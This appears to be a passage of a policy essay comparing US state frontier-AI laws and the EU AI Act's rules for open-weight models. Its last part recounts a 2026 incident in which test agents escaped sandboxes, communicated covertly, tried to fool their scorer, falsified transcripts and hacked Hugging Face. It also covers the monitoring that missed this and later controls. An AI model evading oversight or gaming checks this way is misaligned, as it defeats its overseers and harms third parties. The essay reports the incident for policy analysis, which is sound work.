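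Some risks also come from the company's activities as a whole. A developer might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the other systems and staff involved. It might also use a model with hidden faults to train the next model or to monitor the company's security, and so spread the faults. Rules applied to one model at a time could miss both cases.

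Ball and Ramakrishnan support their proposal by arguing that AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. With drugs, they approve the product, since a manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a pill that has already left the factory riskier.

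The comparison suits hosted models well. Published weights are more like the pill, because the company no longer controls other people's copies. Supervising the company still helps before publication, when it decides what to test and whether to release the weights. But the argument from continuous monitoring is much weaker once the weights are public.

### What a spending threshold misses

A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

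They have more difficulty with firms that trail the frontier. If many cheaper models become able to help with, say, biological weapons, a rule that covers only the largest spenders will not be enough. They admit they have no "very good answer". Strict rules on possessing and using such models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. They are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks, which would help no matter who had built the model.

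Open weights widen this gap because a small firm can start from a published frontier model and skip most of the expense that would have brought it under the rule. The sample $1 billion threshold also applies to foreign companies, so on paper it covers a large Chinese laboratory. If that laboratory sells access to a hosted model in California, the state can threaten its business there. But if it only publishes weights, Californians can use the model even though the laboratory has no office, customer or bank account in the state.

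Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which training one large model triggers duties that cover the developer's conduct more generally. They call this a sensible intermediate step, and the state laws that followed look much like it.

### California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It is narrower than SB 1047, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as a "light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for a developer's safety plan. SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold despite Newsom's complaint about size, so how demanding SB 1047's duties were probably mattered to him at least as much as how it selected models.

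New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws share one template.

These laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

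| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Before release | Public safety framework and a report on each new model | Same, plus a disclosure statement to the state, renewed every two years | Same, plus a disclosure statement, renewed every year |
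| Internal use | Framework covers it; summaries of risk assessments go to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Largely the same as New York |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Audit | None | None | Yearly, by an independent third party |
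| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

All three laws center on a safety framework, in which a large developer describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious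 crime, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), omits SB 1047's general duty of care, its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and its shutdown duty. A developer largely writes its own rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them or for making misleading statements about them. Ordinary negligence law still applies, but these laws do not give the attorney general a new way to sue a developer merely for being careless.

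Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers report. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit by someone with no financial interest in the developer and prohibits fees that depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds nothing equivalent in California or New York. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass.

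All of this could change if Congress overrides the state laws.

### Publishing weights under the three laws

The three laws make no exception for open-weight models. "Deploying" a model includes making it available to others for copying or modification, so publishing weights counts as deployment. When any frontier developer deploys a model, it must publish basic information such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

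The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can upload it with the weights, which leaves outsiders no time to examine the model first. No official has to approve the release. In New York and Illinois, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement, but this mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

The strongest limit on publishing a model's weights may be one that a company sets for itself. If its framework rules out publishing the weights of models above a certain level of risk, breaking that commitment is a violation. This limit applies only to companies that make such a commitment, and they may revise their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

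After publication the developer still has to report critical safety incidents. It can report only those it learns about, and it may learn of an attack with downloaded weights only from the news, or not at all. One type of incident is "unauthorized" modification of the weights that results in death or injury. If the licence allows anyone to modify the model, removing its refusals is presumably authorised and falls outside this type. Another type is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which could include harm done with a published copy. The laws do not make clear whether a heavily modified copy still counts as one of the developer's own models for this purpose.

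The revenue threshold also favours some developers that give their models away. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year, gives its best model away and earns $400 million is not a large frontier developer, unless an affiliate's revenue puts it over the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition would cover it because that definition counts spending. The state laws require only the basic report, incident reports and a few other duties from it. California and New York fine only large developers for failing to publish a document or report an incident, so a smaller one could break these rules without facing that penalty.

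### What is left to downstream modifiers

Under SB 1047, a modifier could become a developer by using 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending $10 million. The later California and New York laws define a frontier developer by whether a person has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. Illinois's shorter wording probably has the same effect. Hardly any downstream modifier comes close to that amount, so a firm that fine-tunes a published frontier model usually owes the state no framework, report or incident notice.

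When one company makes large modifications to another's model, the result may be a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose one company publishes a model that it trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and another adds 3 × 10²⁵ of further training, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The laws count the original training run together with later modifications, so the new model is probably a frontier model. But neither company has used 10²⁶ operations itself, so on one reading of the California and New York definitions, neither is a frontier developer.

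These laws also do not shift responsibility from someone who modifies a model back to its original developer in the way SB 1047 might have. New York's law expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. If a group strips the safeguards from a public model and uses it to attack a power grid, the developer's main obligation under these laws is to have described its risk assessment honestly before release.

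That assessment may not have had to consider such an attack. The three laws count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control, so they exclude an attack that people closely direct, however much the model helps. But SB 1047 would have covered an attack on critical infrastructure if a model gave precise instructions for it.

In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged part of the gap, noting that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. It also told the Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year, with a first assessment due by 1 January 2027. The department must take advice from the open-source community, among others, and prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. It can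 only recommend changes, so a new threshold for developers, or a first one for modifiers, would need another act.

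## Rules on both: the EU AI Act and its open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, as Colorado's law does, and places duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models, as California's does. American states have mostly put these two approaches into separate laws. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these rules, but they lose the exemption once a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

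### How a law on uses came to cover models

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with strict rules for software that screened job applicants, for example, but not for spam filters. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts how the law expanded beyond uses. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warned in August 2021 that the draft did not address models that serve many purposes. Member states' governments began to consider separate treatment for such models that November, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament proposed duties for their developers in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December.

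The Act now treats a product separately from the model inside it. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk AI system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine, which manufacturers can build into civilian or military machines. An inspector can judge the aircraft by its purpose but has to judge the engine by its power, because nobody yet knows where the engine will be used.

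### The rules on uses

The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. It permits high-risk uses, including credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, but sets strict requirements for them. It also has transparency rules, most of which took effect on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) explains these rules in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Chatbot suppliers must design their chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine, and suppliers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must add a marker that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it, and a shop whose cameras read customers' facial expressions must put up a notice.

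A 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into already regulated products, such as machinery. It also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown.

The bank in the Colorado example, which fine-tunes an open-weight model to score loan applicants, would be running a high-risk system in Europe. It would have until December 2027 to meet the requirements. Some deployers will then also have to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, and the Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). National authorities will handle most enforcement against deployers, and many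 were slow to prepare. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

### The rules on model developers

The Act calls a model's developer its "provider" if the developer puts the model on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets this and other terms. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Uploading the weights to a public repository in the course of a commercial activity puts the model on the market, even if the download is free, and makes the uploader,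 rather than the repository, the provider.

The Act covers providers wherever they are based, including a Chinese laboratory with no office in Europe. A developer can stay outside the Act by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company still builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, even though it did not train the model.

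Providers' basic duties are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Systemic risk is, roughly, a danger from the abilities of the most advanced models that can spread at scale through the products built on them. Providers of these models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois. The Act has no revenue condition, so a laboratory whose best model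 passes the threshold is covered in full even if it gives the model away and earns little.

Because compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced models in capability or impact. It may need that power for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Under the guidelines, a developer counts the compute used to generate those outputs, unless they are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore stay below 10²⁵ even if much of its ability comes from a model far above that threshold.

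A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. As the most advanced models improve, more providers of models above 10²⁵ should be able to argue this. But the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model harmless. That refusal seems well founded for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

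### The open-source exemption

Three provisions favour open-source releases. Article 2(12) exempts finished AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless somebody markets or uses them as high-risk systems or they fall under the bans or the transparency rules. These exceptions cover the Act's main rules on uses, so the exemption changes little, and an open-source program for screening job applicants, for example, is still high-risk.

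Articles 53(2) and 54(6) concern models and matter more to developers. Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from informing companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission, published weights and a description of the architecture already provide much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to give, but they reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

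To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence once a product exceeds a set number of users. A qualifying licence may require users to credit the developer or share modified versions on the same terms, and may restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate.

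These conditions are looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition. They allow safety restrictions and do not require developers to release the training code or detailed information about the data, so many open-weight models that do not meet that definition can still qualify.

A model loses the exemption if its provider charges for it. Under the guidelines, a provider is charging if academics use the model for free while businesses pay, if users must buy support to get access, or if the model is available only on the provider's own site and that site charges or carries advertising. Requiring personal data in return for access also counts, unless the provider needs the data only for security. A company can still sell optional services, such as premium tools or support, alongside a free download.

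Z.ai's GLM-5.3 illustrates how the exemption could apply, leaving aside the model's training compute. The model could not have qualified while it was available only through Z.ai's paid service. Once the weights were public, offering the paid hosted version as an option would probably have been compatible with the exemption. It is harder to tell whether the licence qualifies, because it adds a condition for businesses that sell access to the model. If they must pay or obtain a separate licence, GLM-5.3 is not exempt. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash uses the plain MIT licence, which does qualify.

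The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers must meet every obligation however open the licence. The exemption rests on the idea that openness provides transparency, but transparency alone does not ensure that a dangerous model is tested or its risks reduced. Openness can even increase those risks. As Mondaq notes, the Act recognises that a model's release strategy and the possibility of removing its safeguards can affect systemic risk.

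### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Suppose firm A publishes a model with 500 billion weights that it trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training took

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is three times the threshold for systemic risk. Firm A has to notify the Commission and meet all the duties, even if it released the model under the MIT licence.

Firm B then downloads the weights and fine-tunes them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, B becomes the provider of the modified model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The cutoff here is 10²⁵ operations. If A has kept its training compute secret and B cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

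| Compute B uses | Share of A's compute | If B knows or can estimate A's figure | If B cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²² | 0.1% | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 17% | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Provider | Provider |

In the middle row, B's legal position depends on what it can find out about A's training. B can count the weights in the file, but it also needs the number of training tokens, which A may not have published.

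If B becomes the provider, its model counts as posing systemic risk too. B must notify the Commission and carry out its own risk assessment and testing. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the changes it made.

If B stays below the line, the modified model has no new provider. The Commission justifies the line by arguing that A could not reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the risk. This implies that A should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. A is therefore expected to consider copies modified in this way in its own risk assessment. Other laws, such as the EU Product Liability Directive, determine who compensates the victims if a copy does harm.

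The threshold is relative because fine-tuning a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one. SB 1047 used a fixed figure. Neither threshold measures how much a model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, reports cases in which institutions quickly altered the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them, even without a particularly large dataset. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach one third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The threshold is also only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying test. The Commission could therefore still treat someone who used less compute to modify a model as a provider.

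It might need to do so for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose A had used 9 × 10²⁴ operations and B added 2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. The new model is above the threshold, but A's own model is below it and B has used less than a third of A's compute. Under the one-third rule alone, neither firm would have to assess the new model for systemic risk. California's definitions leave a similar gap.

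### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of model providers in general terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code gives companies a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign must do so by other means, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more questions.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask each signatory to write a framework that divides risks into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The signatory must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and no later than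 four weeks after notifying the Commission. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.

Before release, the signatory must also identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. A company that publishes weights has to get this assessment right the first time. It must consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, what software others may connect to the model and what computing power they may use to run it. It must also consider what other models on the market can do, which helps establish the marginal risk of a release.

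After release, signatories must keep monitoring the model and must review their framework at least once a year, or sooner if safeguards become much less effective. A developer that publishes its weights has to rely largely on incident reports and outside research for this monitoring. The Code adapts its security rules to open release. Signatories must protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish them, and not at all if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

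The European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026 had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Some signatories, including Mistral AI and OpenAI, publish open weights, but many of the best-known open-weight publishers are not on the list. Meta declined to sign, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. The Act still binds these companies if they put models on the EU market.

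### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and its recipients included developers of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal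 talks with the AI Office. The open-source exemption does not cover the training summary, so an open-source licence would not excuse any of these companies from publishing one.

Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report that does not name them. A request is not a finding that a company has broken the law. By early December there was no public sign of action against any named open-weight developer, Chinese or otherwise. The follow-up questions that have become public went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed. Uuk reports that the Commission asked both companies about recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response.

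Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GLM-5.3 came out a year too late for this grace period.

The Act originally focused on high-risk uses, but because of the delays, its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable first. The developer of such a model can already be fined, while a bank that uses the model to score loan applicants has another year before the high-risk rules apply.

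### Complaints from open-source developers

Jeremy Howard's objection that legal duties favour big companies applies more strongly to the Act than to SB 1047, because the Act's lower threshold is a thousandth of California's and can cover a small laboratory or a collaborative project. Such a developer must first work out whether it is a provider, whether its licence qualifies and which duties remain. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) is a guide to these questions.

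The European Commission replies that most people who build on open models have no provider duties. Its *General FAQ* presents the one-third rule as a way to let the vast majority of developers adapt existing models without excessive burden. The Act also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The copyright policy and training summary are still real work for a small developer that publishes a general-purpose model, particularly if it assembled its data from many sources.

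A developer might also object that the rule on charging discourages a sensible way to fund open models, which is to charge large businesses and let everyone else use the model for free. But losing the exemption adds fairly modest duties. If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the developer must prepare two sets of documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

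The systemic-risk duties, which apply above 10²⁵ FLOP, are a more serious problem for open release because some of them continue after publication. One reply is that a developer can do the most important work before publishing. It can also ask the Commission to accept that its model is no longer among the most advanced. But the duties continue while the Commission considers the request, so a developer that wants to publish quickly has to meet them anyway.

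### Complaints from safety groups

Safety groups are more worried that the Commission will not use the powers it has. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

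Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, answers that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. According to Arab 48, she points out that the rules cover a model's whole life and that a panel of 60 scientific experts advises the Commission. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These steps make the office more likely to find a violation, but it is not yet clear how it will respond to one.

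Open weights make part of the groups' demand easier to meet. The AI Office can download a public model and test it without relying on the developer, although it cannot determine from the weights alone how much compute went into training. Removing the model from the market is much harder, because a recall order does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

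## Harm before release: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Most of the rules described so far take effect when a company releases a model or when somebody uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models internally when agents running on them escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. The case supports regulating what developers do with a model before release. It also entered the debate over open release, because Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the attack.

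### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tasks in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be isolated from the internet. To measure its models' full capability, it left out safeguards that it applies to the versions it sells. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

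OpenAI was also selling one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards in place. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to the research model. OpenAI (2026) called this model a "pre-release model" in its first statement on 21 July, but said a week later that it had never intended to release the model.

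The agent counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool OpenAI's automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents gained nothing, because the scorer lacked the check they were trying to get around.

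The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the dates below come mostly from the two companies' accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies knew and did |
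|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal OpenAI service | An alert led OpenAI staff to the test and the message board; they let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, removed the agents' access and resumed security tests on 7 July |
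| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI had not yet detected the new escape |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
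| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion on 20 July; it told Hugging Face that day and the public the next |

OpenAI said the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

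Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had several chances to intervene. The staff who responded on 27 June already knew about the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about it or did not realise what it meant. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### Which rules covered an internal test

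A rule triggered by commercial deployment would not have applied, because no customer was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Texas's penalties, for example, require a deployed system. A rule requiring tests before release might never have applied to the research model, since OpenAI did not plan to release it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's statement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* inaccurately describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released".

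California's SB 53 was already in force. Assuming the research model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, OpenAI's safety framework and its regular summaries to the state had to cover the model's internal use. But the law sets no standard for test environments, and it may not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, but it is debatable whether this meets the definition.

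The reporting deadline would also have mattered. If the June takeover had been a reportable incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have fallen on 30 June, but those states' laws do not take effect until January 2027. A report would not have stopped the tests by itself, but it would have made someone outside the team consider whether the tests should continue.

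The EU AI Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, so it probably did not cover the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol gives the Commission a stronger basis for asking questions, because the Act requires providers of the most capable models on the EU market to report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce that requirement until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack.

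Even SB 1047 would not have required a risk assessment before ExploitGym, because ExploitGym was an evaluation. The bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol before training a model, but to assess its risks only before releasing it or using it internally for something other than training and evaluation.

OpenAI had obligations to California that did not depend on any release. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and a committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The agreement resembles an entity-based rule for a single company.

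### Incidents at other developers

METR had warned in 2025 that models could be dangerous before release, and more than one incident in 2026 supported the warning. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic and Google reported similar incidents of unauthorised access during security evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

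METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count includes agents that faked results or acted against a user's intentions, not only break-ins. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe the company has found.

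OpenAI argues in its defence that California is singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it strengthens the case for a rule that covers all developers.

### How far existing law reaches

Opponents of rules on development can reply that the law already covered this conduct. Perault argues that existing law applies to whoever does the harm, and this argument extends easily to an AI developer. Computer-crime law prohibits unauthorised access, and negligence law can make a careless company pay for damage it should have foreseen. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so it may have broken the terms of its contract.

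Two lawsuits are now testing part of this reply. On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. Hugging Face had already indicated that it would not take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST bases its right to sue on the state's unfair competition law and on the staff time and money it spent responding to the incident. It does not claim to have been hacked itself. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

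The anti-hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission or causes such access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also cites a California law, in force since January, under which a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Even under that law, LASST probably still has to show what OpenAI knew. OpenAI maintains that it did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July. The June and July alerts may be more useful in a negligence case, where the question is what the company should have foreseen, but Hugging Face is the natural party to bring one.

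California's lawsuit does not depend on Hugging Face's cooperation. Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, and asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI in the complaint of answering the state's subpoenas largely with public information and blog posts. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published a detailed report.

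The fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The court might count many more violations, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more. But both suits began after the harm. Existing law can compensate a victim and may make other developers more careful, but it gave nobody outside OpenAI a reason to look at the tests in June.

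### What a licence could have changed

Opponents can also argue that a licence would not have fixed a faulty test environment, and this is true of part of what happened. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which a licensing inspector would probably have missed too. The safety committee required by the 2025 agreement did not prevent the intrusion either.

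But several of the failures did not involve unknown flaws. OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. OpenAI also found that, in a later version of the test, agents running with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That setup could prevent the test from measuring a model's full abilities, but monitoring the agents would not.

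Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that stronger security controls will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI now monitors all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A legislature could require such measures, along with reporting and outside investigation. The objection to licensing, though strong against a single permission granted before training, is therefore much weaker against continuing duties during internal use.

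Such duties suit the period before release because the developer still holds every copy of the model. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it locked away the weights. It could not have done this if the weights had been public. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### The defenders' open-weight model

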